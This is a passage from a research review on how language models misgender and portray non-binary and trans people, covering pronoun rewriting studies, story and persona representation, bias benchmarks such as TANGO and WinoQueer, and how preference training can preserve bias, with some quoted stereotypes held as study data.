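The profiles can introduce errors. Hossain and colleagues inferred which gendered nouns suited each person from that person's pronouns, so the profile of someone who uses "she" would list feminine nouns. But a non-binary person who uses "she" may not want to be called an actress. Two examples in the paper also list feminine terms for Page and for Buck Angel, a trans man, apparently by mistake. A correction program that relied on such a profile would misgender people in text that had been right.

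GPT-4 is now old, and newer models would probably raise fewer false alarms, but they would still need an accurate profile and the person's consent to use it. None of the 30 public figures used a neopronoun, so the experiment did not test how well a program can correct text about someone who uses "xe".

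## Assuming he or she when no gender is given

People often ask a model to write about someone without giving that person's pronouns. A note may mention only "the new nurse", and a request for a story usually leaves the characters' genders up to the model. The model then falls back on the pronouns its training text tends to pair with a name, a job or a relationship. If a writer mentions "my wife", for instance, the model will probably describe the writer as a man. As Dev and colleagues pointed out in 2021, models misgender non-binary people this way simply by lacking information about them.

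Trinley and colleagues tested whether job stereotypes cause such choices. They searched six open models for the internal numbers that carry the stereotype. They then copied those numbers from a run on a text about one job into a run on a text about another, and checked whether the model switched to the pronoun stereotypical of the first job. It did so in 60% to 90% of cases at the best layer, depending on the model. Some of those matches may be coincidences, because the stereotypical pronoun was sometimes also the stated or the most recent one. Still, the stereotype had to compete with the pronoun given in each text, and it has less competition when a text gives no pronoun.

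### How a tendency becomes a rule

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences about an unnamed librarian, of which 594 continue with "she", 396 with "he" and ten with "they". A model that always writes the most probable pronoun will write "she" every time, so it turns a 60/40 split between "she" and "he" into 100/0 and never writes "they".

Chatbots usually choose at random among the probable words, but a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the likeliest one. If pronoun *i* has probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the model writes it with probability:

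p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

| Temperature | she | he | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 39.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 63.0% | 36.7% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 0.02% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.75 barely changes the balance between "she" and "he", but it removes nearly three quarters of the uses of "they". A developer who checked only the "she" and "he" columns would miss this drop.

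Even if a model sampled at temperature 1 and matched the training text's proportions exactly, it would still use another pronoun 99 times out of 100 for a librarian who uses "they".

### Rewriting ordinary notes

ProText, the collection that includes the note about Mrs. Thompson, is the best test of this in everyday writing. Kotek and colleagues built it by paying 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States to write 640 short texts, averaging 66 words. Each assignment specified how to refer to the main person (by name, job, title or kinship word), whether that word was stereotypically male, female or neither, and whether to use "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. The writers chose everything else. One wrote an email about a firefighter called "she", and another wrote a tribute to a teacher, Miss Wren, called "they".

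In April 2025, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text twice, once in a journalistic style and once to make it funnier, for a total of about 2,560 rewrites. A grading program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the pronouns in each one. The researchers also checked the labels by hand, which was necessary because the program was right only 43% of the time when it reported that a rewrite used no pronoun for the main person.

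The models misgendered the person in under 5% of cases when the original used "he" or "she", but both often introduced "he" or "she" when it used "they" or no pronoun. Kotek and colleagues call such gendering "common" but show its rates only on charts, without giving a number in the text.

The added pronouns followed gender stereotypes. A nurse tended to become "she" and a doctor "he". For roles with no strong stereotype, such as healthcare worker, the models chose "he" more often than "she". In one humorous rewrite, Gemini wrote that a social worker "graced us with her presence" and later called them a "nice lady", though the original said only "the social worker". Stereotype may not fully explain that case, because the original uses "her" for the writer's grandmother and the model may partly have been repeating that pronoun.

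Titles and kinship words led to more errors than names, and jobs led to the fewest. Kotek and colleagues suggest that developers have reduced bias mainly for jobs, because the standard tests are about jobs, and that the improvement has not spread to other words. If so, further training could close the gap. Alternatively, Kotek suggests in a blog post about the research, words like "Mrs." and "husband" may be more strongly associated with a gender, in which case some of the "errors" are ordinary readings of those words.

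### Which changes count as errors

That second explanation is possible because the scoring rules can conflict. They allow a rewrite to use pronouns that match the gender cues in the original, but forbid it to add a gendered pronoun that the original did not contain. When a text says "husband" and uses no pronoun, the first rule allows "he" and the second forbids it.

| Original | Rewrite | Under the scoring rules | Another way to read it |
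|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse, no pronoun | she | Error | Still an error, since the job doesn't indicate gender |
| Molly's husband, no pronoun | he | Error if only pronouns count as cues | A reasonable inference from "husband" |
| Mrs. Thompson, "they" | she | Error | Matches the title but overrides the pronoun |
| A florist, "he" | they | Allowed | Misgendering, if he wants "he" |

If "husband" is accepted as a cue, many of the errors for titles and kinship words, the categories with the highest rates, no longer count as errors. The Thompson rewrite is harder to excuse, because the writer had used "they" throughout, and a request to change the style is no reason to change the pronoun. The breakdown by stereotype combines originals that used "they" with originals that had no pronoun, so it can't show how often the program replaced "they" and how often it added "he" or "she" where there had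 been no pronoun.

The last row of the table favours the model. Gemini sometimes changed "he" to "they", which Kotek and colleagues did not count as misgendering. This happened to a florist, a hairdresser and a graphic designer who were all "he" in the original. The researchers never saw it happen to someone whose pronoun fitted the stereotype for the job, such as a male mechanic, so even the neutral rewrites followed stereotypes.

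### Partners, writers and neighbours

The main rates count only mistakes about the person each text describes. Other mistakes affected 2.2% of the data, or about 56 rewrites, and several of these involved couples. In one text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote that "her husband" came home. In another, the writer is upset that Emma has broken up with them, and Gemini called Emma "his partner". When a third writer looked forward to calling Kelsey "my wife", Gemini's version had Kelsey making "an honest man" of the writer. Each time, the model assumed the couple was a man and a woman, which rules out same-sex couples as well as anyone non-binary. Translation programs do this too. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* shows that Google Translate, when translating into Italian, used a feminine noun for a boy's "partner" and a masculine one for a girl's.

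The models also assigned genders to people who had written about themselves only as "I". For example, when a writer described straying into a national park while hunting, a model wrote that the hunter "found himself" in a confrontation with a warden.

Other rewrites turned one person into several. "We've just met Mr. Jackson next door. They seem fine" became a joke about "the Jacksons", and a roofer who "came pretty quickly" became "these guys". The roofer may have brought a colleague, so the Mr. Jackson example is the clearer error. Older coreference systems also confused singular and plural "they".

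One of the mistakes that Kotek and colleagues list is doubtful. They say Gemini gendered a neutral noun when it changed "Regina's spouse" to "Regina's husband". But the original also says that Regina will be happy to see "him", which is a cue to the spouse's gender.

Developers have since replaced both models, and two prompts are a small sample of what people ask for. The journalistic prompt also encouraged pronouns and descriptions of people, so it may have produced more gendering than a plain request to fix the spelling would. Kotek writes that reviewers' first question was why the study did not include more models and prompts, and confidently predicts that more would give the same result, but other research suggests that the task matters a great deal.

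*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* gave 22 models openings such as "My friend is a doctor" and recorded the pronouns in their continuations. Most models used singular "they" so often that the researchers excluded it from the scores to avoid skewing them. Models that assume a gender when rewriting a colleague's note may therefore avoid doing so when continuing a one-sentence opening about a friend.

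Leaving out "they" makes those scores hard to use here. The index treats an even spread over the other ten sets of pronouns as perfectly fair:

fairness = 1 − Σ (share of each set − 1/10)²

A model that always writes "he" gets 0.10, and one that writes "he" and "she" equally often gets 0.60. But a model that writes "they" 99 times and "he" once also gets 0.10, because the score excludes "they" and counts only the "he". To get a perfect score, a model would have to call one friend in ten "xe" and another one in ten "thon", but no population uses pronouns in those proportions.

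### Who appears in generated stories

Even when a model invents its characters, and so misgenders nobody, it can leave non-binary people out of everything it writes. Detecting this requires a large number of stories.

For the largest count, *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories in 2023 from five models, including ChatGPT and Claude 2. The prompts described everyday American scenes, such as two romantic partners going on a date, without mentioning gender. To find each character's pronouns and titles, they trained a version of ChatGPT on 150 examples they had labelled by hand, because the available models were worse at recognising non-binary characters.

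In the half of the stories where neither character had power over the other, characters with non-binary pronouns made up less than 0.5% in every model except ChatGPT 3.5, which reached 3.9% in classroom stories. Shieh and colleagues compared this with the population using a ratio:

representation ratio = share of characters / share of people

The median ratio for non-binary characters was 0.10, meaning they appeared about a tenth as often as expected from census figures. More than 97% of the love stories were about a man and a woman. The ratio was 0.28 for couples of two women and 0.04 for couples of two non-binary people.

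The ratio of 0.10 is less precise than it looks because estimates of the non-binary population vary widely. If 0.1% of characters are non-binary, the ratio is 0.10 against a population share of 1%, but 0.38 against the 0.26% that the Office for National Statistics gives for young people in the UK. The count also treats "they" as a sign that a character is non-binary. If some stories use it only to leave gender open, the true share is even lower.

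Newer models avoid gender more often, at least for animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to continue a line in which a talking bear, cat, pig or other animal says it must go somewhere. They labelled 23,800 stories by the pronouns used for the animal and compared them with 1,327 continuations written by readers of The Pudding, an online magazine.

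| Written by | Neutral pronoun or none | he | she |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |

When the models did give an animal a gender, they made it male 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for the human writers. GPT-5.1 was the most male-centred of the six models, much more so than OpenAI's older GPT-4o, so newer models are not always more balanced.

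In the "neutral" stories, the models almost always wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. Only two of the 23,800 stories used singular "they" for an animal. Finkley and colleagues also varied the temperature, between 0.5 and 1.25 depending on the model, and found no significant change in the pronouns. This fits the librarian example, where small changes in temperature mostly affect a pronoun that is already too rare to notice.

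Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender can erase people. A model can seem fair because it writes "the pig" instead of "she", even though nearly all the characters it does gender are male. Their evidence is good for female characters, whom people included six times as often as the models did. For non-binary characters, the argument rests more on logic, since a pig without a pronoun is no more non-binary than it is female. "It" is also an ordinary word for an animal, so these stories may not show how the models would write about people.

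Readers disagree about neutral characters too. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people of different genders read ChatGPT's stories about a "person" whose gender the prompt left open. Some non-binary participants liked the neutrality, but others felt overlooked. One of those who felt overlooked said, "It could have written this story about the non-binary person."

In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund closely read generated stories in English and Swedish and similarly found that the models often treated dominant identities as the default. Readers will usually assume that a story's hero is a man or a woman unless something indicates otherwise, even if the story never says so.

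Other large collections of stories can't show how often non-binary characters appear, because of how the researchers recorded gender. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had ten models write 75 stories for each of 106 jobs, or 79,500 in all. It inferred each main character's gender from the first name, so a non-binary character called Sarah would count as a woman. It also excluded characters whose names were split almost evenly between men and women, including any who were non-binary. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) analysed roughly 150,000 children's stories but looked only at "he" and "she", which it acknowledges as a limitation.

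### When personas have a gender field

Companies and researchers also use models to invent personas, profiles of imaginary people who stand in for customers or survey respondents. A persona usually has a stated gender, so researchers don't have to infer it from pronouns. Results for personas are much less consistent than those for stories.

*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) had GPT-4o create ten personas, which alternated between male and female. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models only the answers to a personality test and had them create a matching person. Nearly all the personas from most models were again men or women, but 29% of GPT-4o's were non-binary, a share that varied little over ten trials.

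GPT-4o made none of its ten personas non-binary with one prompt and 29% with another. Ten is too few to establish a rate, but if the model made 29% of its personas non-binary whatever the prompt, a group of ten would include none only about 3% of the time, so the prompt evidently matters. A request for a list of office workers may lead the model to balance men and women, while a form with a gender field may lead it to vary the answers.

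Almost a third is far above any estimate of the non-binary share of the population. Models therefore don't always leave non-binary people out, but overrepresenting them is not much better for simulating public opinion, since the invented non-binary respondents would strongly influence the result.

Developers can also set the gender proportions themselves. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a bank of 743,010 invented profiles, of which 48.9% are female, 49.1% male and 2.0% non-binary. Its developers deliberately kept the gender mix close to balanced, so the 2.0% reflects their choice rather than a model's default. The bank still contains nearly 15,000 non-binary profiles, many more than a model would supply if it chose the most likely gender each time.

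### Rewriting, avoiding and asking

One remedy is to change "he" and "she" to "they" after the model has generated its text. Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, trained a model to do this without any examples labelled by people, and it got under 1% of words wrong. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) describes a rule-based version. A grammar parser first identifies the role of ambiguous words such as "her" and "his". The program then swaps the pronouns, and a language model corrects the remaining errors. It can also replace nouns, for instance "barman" with "bartender".

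An error rate of 1% is less impressive than it sounds because most words in a text don't need changing. In a 66-word note with five gendered pronouns, a program that did nothing would get only 7.6% of the words wrong. A 1% error rate would mean about two wrong words in every three such notes. That is good enough for a draft that someone will read through. The grammar is probably no longer the hard part, since current chatbots handle singular "they" fluently.

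The harder problem is deciding whose pronouns to change. The error rate measures whether the program produced the neutral sentence correctly, not whether the person wanted it. A rewriter that neutralised every pronoun would change a trans woman's stated "she" to "they", which misgenders her. A safer design would compare the model's text with the original and neutralise only the pronouns the model had added. It would change the social worker's "her presence" to "their presence" but keep "her" for the grandmother. To do this, the program would need to identify reliably which person each pronoun refers to. It would also have to catch "lady", which isn't a pronoun.

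Avoiding pronouns carries less risk of misgendering anyone, and people do it too. The writer of one ProText note, who wants to give some furniture to Leslie, uses the name four times in a few lines. Models can do it more smoothly. GPT-4o described one writer as "an individual" whose partner wanted to go skydiving, and another as a "local resident" announcing "their engagement". As in translation, though, avoiding pronouns is wrong when the text gives the person's pronoun.

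The third remedy is to ask the user. As in translation, this helps only if the user knows the answer. A question is worth the interruption for a reference letter or a medical summary, but a program that asked about every person in a long email thread would soon annoy users into answering carelessly. Mrs. Thompson's case needed no question because the note already contained the answer.

When referring to real people, it makes sense for a model to keep any pronoun given in the text, use the name or "they" if none is given, and ask only if the choice matters and the cues conflict. Using "they" for someone whose pronouns are unknown can be wrong, but it doesn't assume a gender and is easy to correct.

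For fictional characters, Finkley and colleagues recommend that developers spread genders more evenly instead of suppressing gender. Assigning genders this way suits an invented character, such as a bear in a story, but would be a terrible way to write about a real person whose gender is unknown. Matching the share of non-binary people in the population would still leave non-binary characters rare. If one main character in 100 were non-binary, a child who generated ten stories would have less than a 10% chance of meeting one. A developer who wants most children to meet one has to choose a higher share, as authors and publishers already do when they decide whom a book is about.

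## How models portray non-binary people, and what preference training changes

A model can use a person's pronouns correctly and still portray that person as confused, tragic or dangerous. To measure this, researchers have models continue a sentence about someone and score the result, or test which groups a model more readily associates with an insult. The clearest results for non-binary people come from small, older models. Studies of newer chatbots find much less open hostility, but they usually treat trans people as one group.

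### How models respond to a disclosed gender

The second part of the TANGO test set looks at what a model writes after a prompt discloses someone's gender. Ovalle and colleagues combined 1,520 names, 52 gender words and 18 ways of disclosing a gender, all from the Non-Binary Wiki, into 1.4 million prompts. For their main comparison, they had small versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT continue prompts such as "Cypress is genderfluid and", using 100 different names.

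The researchers removed the opening from each text so that the gender word in it couldn't affect the toxicity score. Google's Perspective then scored each continuation from 0 to 1, where toxic means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

| Gender in the opening | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| man | 0.5% |
| gender-neutral | 1% |
| agender | 2% |
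| nonbinary | 3% |
| transgender | 3% |
| woman | 4% |
| gender nonconforming | 9% |
| genderqueer | 11% |
| genderfluid | 16% |

Taken together, the trans and non-binary labels had a toxic share of 6%, compared with 2% for men and women. But three labels account for most of that gap, and "nonbinary" itself had a slightly lower toxic share than "woman". The average is therefore a poor guide to how these models treated any particular non-binary person, because much depended on which word that person used.

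Perspective's toxicity scores are also unreliable for this kind of text, because identity words can raise them. One flagged GPT-Neo continuation contains only the claim that Merlyn, who is genderqueer, has "a history of being a lesbian", followed by two repetitions that Merlyn is a lesbian. It is badly written, and "she" may be the wrong pronoun, but it contains no insult. OPT had the highest share of toxic continuations of the three models and also tended to repeat itself, so repetition may have inflated its scores.

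To check Perspective, transgender members of the team read 20 flagged continuations about transgender people and judged 19 of them toxic. This suggests that few of its flags for the word "transgender" are false alarms. The check doesn't measure how often Perspective wrongly flags "genderqueer", or how much politely worded hostility it misses.

Other detectors make similar mistakes. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) is about models that tend to mark slurs as harmful even when queer people have reclaimed them. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) reviews several studies in which models mistook neutral or affectionate queer slang for abuse.

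The models had evidently learned to treat trans and non-binary people's bodies as a topic for comment. This pattern is visible in the continuations and doesn't depend on the scorer. After the opening about Cypress, OPT wrote that Cypress "has a penis" and called the gender fluidity "a bit of a stretch". Of all mentions of genitals, 98.9% followed a trans or non-binary label. Seven of the table's nine labels were trans or non-binary, so an even spread would have been about 78%.

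### Comparing stereotypes in pairs of sentences

For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences, rather than using toxicity scorers. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ group, as in "No one likes transgender people because they are faking their identity." The other is the same sentence with "cisgender" (not transgender) or "straight" in place of the group's name.

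For a left-to-right model, each sentence gets a score that adds up the log-probabilities of the words the two versions share:

score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all the words before uᵢ)

The identity word isn't among the words *u*, so the model doesn't lose points just because "nonbinary" is rare. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the sentence about the LGBTQ+ group scores higher, so a model with no preference would get 50.

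The average score over 20 models was 66.5. The score for non-binary people was 70.8, the second highest of nine groups after asexual people (75.9), and the score for transgender people was 65.4. On this test, stereotypes about non-binary people were somewhat stronger than those about trans people in general, even though the press writes about trans people much more often.

Felkner and colleagues interpret 66.5 as meaning that models link these stereotypes with queer people about twice as often as with straight people. That overstates what the score measures. It counts the pairs in which the insult is more likely for each group, and a pair counts the same whether the insult is a thousand times more likely for one group or only 1% more likely. It doesn't measure how often a model writes these sentences, so a model could score 90 and almost never write any of them.

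The choice of comparison word also matters, because "cisgender" appears mainly in writing about gender, where insults aimed at cisgender people are uncommon. A high score, like hostile neighbouring words in word embeddings, may also come from text that condemns the stereotype.

Results for single models are also unstable. The large version of BERT scored 75.9 for non-binary people when it kept capital letters and 33.6 when it ignored them. It seems unlikely that capitalization determines whether a model portrays non-binary people negatively or positively, so the average over many models is safer to use than any single score.

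Felkner and colleagues then trained 16 of the models further, once on 118,894 news articles about LGBTQ+ issues and once on 4.3 million tweets, many of them by LGBTQ+ people. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with news and to 49.5 with tweets. The tweet average is close to the ideal of 50, but it combines scores from models that still favoured the stereotypes and models that now favoured the reverse, such as GPT-2 XL at 36.7. Both kinds of text reduced bias against non-binary people much less than bias against the LGBTQ+ community as a whole, and news reduced it more than tweets did.

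Researchers have since adapted the test to other languages. *WinoQueer-NL* confirmed with 43 queer Dutch speakers that 145 of 171 translated stereotypes exist in the Netherlands, and added 22 new ones, including the claim that people keep changing their pronouns. The models' average score was close to the neutral value of 50, but scores were consistently highest for stereotypes about transgender and non-binary people. One model preferred the stereotype in 97% of pairs about transgender people, while one result for gay people was as low as 6%. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) surveyed people for a German version and also asked whether AI had discriminated against them personally, which a sentence test cannot measure.

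### Subtler patterns in newer chatbots

Developers train chatbots not to produce the insults that these tests look for. For *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, researchers asked two popular models real questions about trans identity from Quora. The answers generally supported trans people, even when the question was openly hostile. Some answers were still highly transphobic, but more often the bias was subtle enough that readers needed to know trans communities well to notice it.

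*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, a study from February 2026, used an indirect test. Its researchers gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, lists of five positive and five negative words and told them to pair each word with "transgender" or "cisgender". The bias score is:

bias = N_t / (P_t + N_t) + P_c / (P_c + N_c) − 1

N_t and P_t are the numbers of negative and positive words that the model paired with "transgender", and N_c and P_c are those for "cisgender". If a model gives "transgender" four negative words and one positive, and "cisgender" the opposite, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model paired every negative word with "transgender".

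Most scores were above zero in both English and Spanish, especially for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. The models showed no bias when the researchers asked them directly. But because the task forces a choice, a model with a very slight preference that would never otherwise affect its output could still give nearly every negative word to the same group.

The researchers therefore tried a task closer to a real decision, in which each model acted as a scheduler and had to give a medical appointment to one of two invented patients, one cisgender and one transgender. The OpenAI and Gemini models gave significantly more HIV, sexual health and mental health appointments to the transgender patient. For gynaecology and breast care, most models preferred the cisgender patient. That preference could delay care for a trans man who needs it, although choosing a cisgender woman over a trans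 woman would be medically reasonable for some of these appointments. Adding symptoms of equal urgency to both profiles weakened the models' preferences but didn't remove them.

All of these results compare "transgender" with "cisgender", and the study has no separate result for non-binary people. Non-binary patients might fare worse, because a scheduler that infers medical needs from gender has even less information to use, or better, because the models have fewer stereotypes to apply. Repeating the test with non-binary patients would be easy.

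The newest evidence has the same gap. Parsons (2026), in *Revealed*, describes an investigation by QueerAF, a community news outlet for LGBTQIA+ readers, with the trans researcher Chloe Turner. They wrote 168 questions based on a survey of QueerAF's readers and put each one to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Of the 504 answers, 94% used at least one legal or medical term.

The headline describes this as framing trans people as "medical or legal issues", but one term per answer is weak evidence for that. A reply that mentions the NHS once in ten paragraphs counts the same as one written like a diagnosis. Many of the questions were about healthcare, policy or politics, where such terms are hard to avoid. Without a comparison using the same questions about another group, we also can't tell whether 94% is unusual. QueerAF is open about its point of view, and readers who worry about AI may have sent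 in the questions most likely to produce bad answers.

The quoted answers support a narrower criticism. When asked why some people are transgender, all three models wrote about biological, developmental or psychological factors. Parsons argues that this omits a view now common among trans people, that being trans is simply one kind of human diversity. But the question was about causes, and ChatGPT added that being transgender is generally not thought to be a choice or a result of bad parenting. QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026), a follow-up analysis, concedes that the models gave queer communities "a sort-of OK airing" and objects mainly to their omissions.

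### What trans and non-binary people object to

These tests all start from the researchers' idea of a bad answer. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) instead started by surveying 120 trans and non-binary people in the United States and holding five workshops with 20 paid experts from the same communities, 14 of whom were non-binary. They used the answers to build a taxonomy of harms with five categories.

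| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Representational | Every story about a trans character is about being trans |
| Interpersonal | A model explains how to spot someone who isn't out |
| Quality of service | A model lectures a user about a slur the user has reclaimed |
| Social system | A model treats the existence of trans people as a debate |
| Allocative | Poor answers keep people from jobs, housing or healthcare |

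More than half of the harmful behaviours fall in the first category, and several of these concern non-binary people specifically. Participants feared that models would discuss trans people only as men and women unless told otherwise, and that any non-binary characters they wrote would nearly always be thin, white and androgynous. One expert expected models to be especially inaccurate about non-binary people, because official records often list them as male or female.

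Some of these harms appear only across many answers. One thin, androgynous non-binary character is fine, but it is harmful if a model almost never writes any other kind. Ungless and colleagues call this a distributional harm, as opposed to a pointwise harm such as a slur, which is bad every time. In their own trial, they asked for five plots for a play about a transgender man called Alex, and all five were about his identity. When they left out "transgender", none were.

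Ungless and colleagues also ran a small test of five models with 972 creative prompts about 36 identities. No model made transition the focus of more than 20% of its answers about transgender people. Most models, though not Claude Sonnet, were more likely to focus on bad experiences of gender when the character was trans or non-binary. Only ChatGPT refused requests about transgender people significantly more often than other requests. Gemini Pro graded all the answers, including its own, and people checked only about 2% of them. The researchers call the test a "toy example", and it shouldn't be used to rank the models.

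### How preference training can preserve a bias

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chatbot in two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better.

One widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. It compares both with a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, so that the new model doesn't drift too far from where it started. If *r* is the reward that the preferences imply for an answer, the ideal result for any two answers A and B is:

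P_new(A) / P_new(B) = [P_ref(A) / P_ref(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β]

The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Suppose the reference is a quarter as likely to continue a sentence about a genderfluid person with a sneer as with an ordinary remark. If the preference data don't cover the subject, the two continuations may have equal rewards. The last factor is then 1, so the ratio stays at a quarter and the bias remains after any amount of preference training.

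Preference training can also enlarge a bias. With β at 0.1, a reward 0.1 higher for the sneer multiplies the ratio by *e*, or about 2.7, and raises it from 0.25 to 0.68. This can happen without anyone deliberately preferring the sneer. For example, raters might prefer vivid stories to dull ones, and a model might have learned that vivid stories about trans people are sad.

### Sixteen models before and after training

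*The Root Shapes the Fruit* compared four models, two from the Pythia family and two from Llama, each in four versions: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO and one with both. The developers had trained the last three versions on the same preference data, which was meant to make models helpful and harmless but contained few mentions of trans and non-binary people.

The models generated five continuations for each of 90,000 openings from TANGO. A classifier labelled each continuation as showing negative, neutral or positive regard for the person. The table gives the percentage of continuations labelled negative for trans and non-binary identities minus the percentage for men and women.

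| Model | Base | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, the usual way to train a chatbot, widened the gap in three of the four models and left it unchanged in the other. In Llama 13B, the gap more than tripled. Supervised fine-tuning appears to be the main cause for Llama, since it widened the gap before any preference training.

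DPO alone did better, but it clearly reduced the gap only in the two Pythia models. The paper's text reports a significant reduction in three of the four models. However, the gap for Llama 7B went from 7.0 to 6.8, a change well within the margin of error, and the gap for Llama 13B more than doubled.

The paper suggests why fine-tuning might do harm. Some preference pairs contain insults or sexual material so that the model can learn to refuse. DPO trains the model on both the good and the bad answer, so it can learn the difference, but fine-tuning uses only the chosen answer, including any hostile wording it repeats. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, for instance by removing those examples and retraining the model.

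"Negative regard" also covers very different kinds of text. One opening describes someone called Gentle as an "out and proud" bigender person. The base version of Llama 13B continued by saying that Gentle was transitioning, a process that was slow but "important to both of us". After DPO, the model wrote that Gentle is "living a lie" and fears being fired if the bosses find out. Saying that Gentle is "living a lie" is an insult, but being fired is a danger that many trans people face.

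The researchers read 100 continuations in which training had turned a neutral portrayal sharply negative. Depending on the model, 4% to 32% were about social rejection, 11% to 27% about hardship and 4% to 27% about sex. Readers may disagree about whether stories of hardship are harmful. When Ungless and colleagues asked how often creative writing about trans and non-binary people should mention discrimination or poverty, 47 respondents wanted the same rate as for anyone else, 41 wanted a higher rate and 16 wanted a lower one.

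Regard and toxicity also give different results for coming-out language. In the original TANGO study, "came out as genderfluid" usually led to less toxic text than "is genderfluid". Here, phrases like "came out as" led to more negative regard. Both results may be right, since a sad coming-out story can still be polite, but a developer who checked only one measure would misjudge the other.

In a second experiment, the researchers used 15,600 WinoQueer pairs to examine what training had rewarded. For each sentence, they calculated how much its log-probability had changed from the reference model, log(P_new / P_ref). They counted how often the stereotype gained more when it was about trans or non-binary people than when it was about men and women. An unbiased model would score 50%. Seven of the eight trained models scored significantly above that, and Llama 13B with both steps scored highest,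 at 91.5%.

This comparison shows that training meant to make the models harmless affected the two groups differently. Because it compares changes in probability, it doesn't show which sentence is more likely under the finished model. A stereotype that was almost impossible under the reference model could become many times more likely and still be almost impossible.

The paper's title implies that bias carries over from the base model, but its evidence for this is weak. The reference model's preference for a stereotype correlated with what the trained model rewarded at 0.21 at most, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. In the Pythia models, the correlation was negative or close to zero. The most biased model by this measure, Llama 13B with both steps, had a correlation of only 0.08. Something in the training data or the method must have added bias.

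Most of the gender words in TANGO come from a wiki about non-binary people, so the first experiment is better evidence of how models portray them than studies of the word "transgender" are. It is weak evidence about current chatbots, which are far larger and whose developers use other methods and much more data. The paper's more lasting contribution is its review of the bias tests that developers had reported for 15 leading chatbots. Those tests covered men and women thoroughly and everyone else barely at all, so such tests could not have detected the changes in the table.

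### What should models be trained to do?

Preference training needs somebody to decide which answer is better. For text about non-binary people, that decision is political as well as technical, and people hold at least three different views on it.

Some people want models to use whatever pronoun a person has stated. They argue that the person knows best, that misgendering probably does some harm, and that using "they" takes the writer little effort. One can also hold this view without an opinion about gender, because a program asked to polish a note, like the one about Thompson, shouldn't change the pronouns in it.

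Others argue that "man", "woman", "he" and "she" refer to sex, and that gender identity, a private sense of oneself that nobody else can check, shouldn't change what public words mean. They say medicine, sport, prisons and crime statistics need plain words for sex, and that a report calling a male suspect "she" misleads its readers. They also see using a stated pronoun as endorsing a belief they don't hold. In their view, making this a model's default for millions of people favors one side of the dispute while appearing neutral.

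This argument is stronger for "she" and "he" than for "they", because someone who calls a colleague "they" hasn't said anything false about the colleague's body. A model also rarely has information about a person's sex and would have to guess it from the name, which is how models came to misgender men called Katherine. Critics can reply that the text often makes a person's sex clear, and that people who ask for "they" are asking others to accept an identity, not just to avoid mentioning sex. A model could avoid pronouns, but that removes a chosen pronoun and so satisfies only one side.

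A third view is that a model is a writing tool and, like a word processor, should follow its user without correcting their beliefs. People on both sides could then write as they like. But the person described is often not the user. A manager's choice of pronoun in a performance review affects an employee who never sees the prompt. A survey respondent quoted by Ungless and colleagues also worried that a model that readily agrees could lead a hostile user further into misinformation.

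| Request | Follow the person described | Use words for sex only | Follow the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish a note that calls a colleague "they" | they | he or she, if the sex is known | they |
| Write "he" for a colleague who uses "they" | they | he, if the colleague is male | he |
| Write a short biography of a singer who uses "they", with no other instructions | they | he or she | No answer |

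In the first case, following the person and following the user lead to the same word, and many people who would never write "they" would still not want software to alter someone else's text. Most of the rewriting and summarising errors found in earlier tests are of this kind, so developers could fix them without settling the wider dispute. In the second case, the two conflict. The third case shows why "follow the user" can't be a complete rule, since most users give no instructions about pronouns and the developer has to choose a default.

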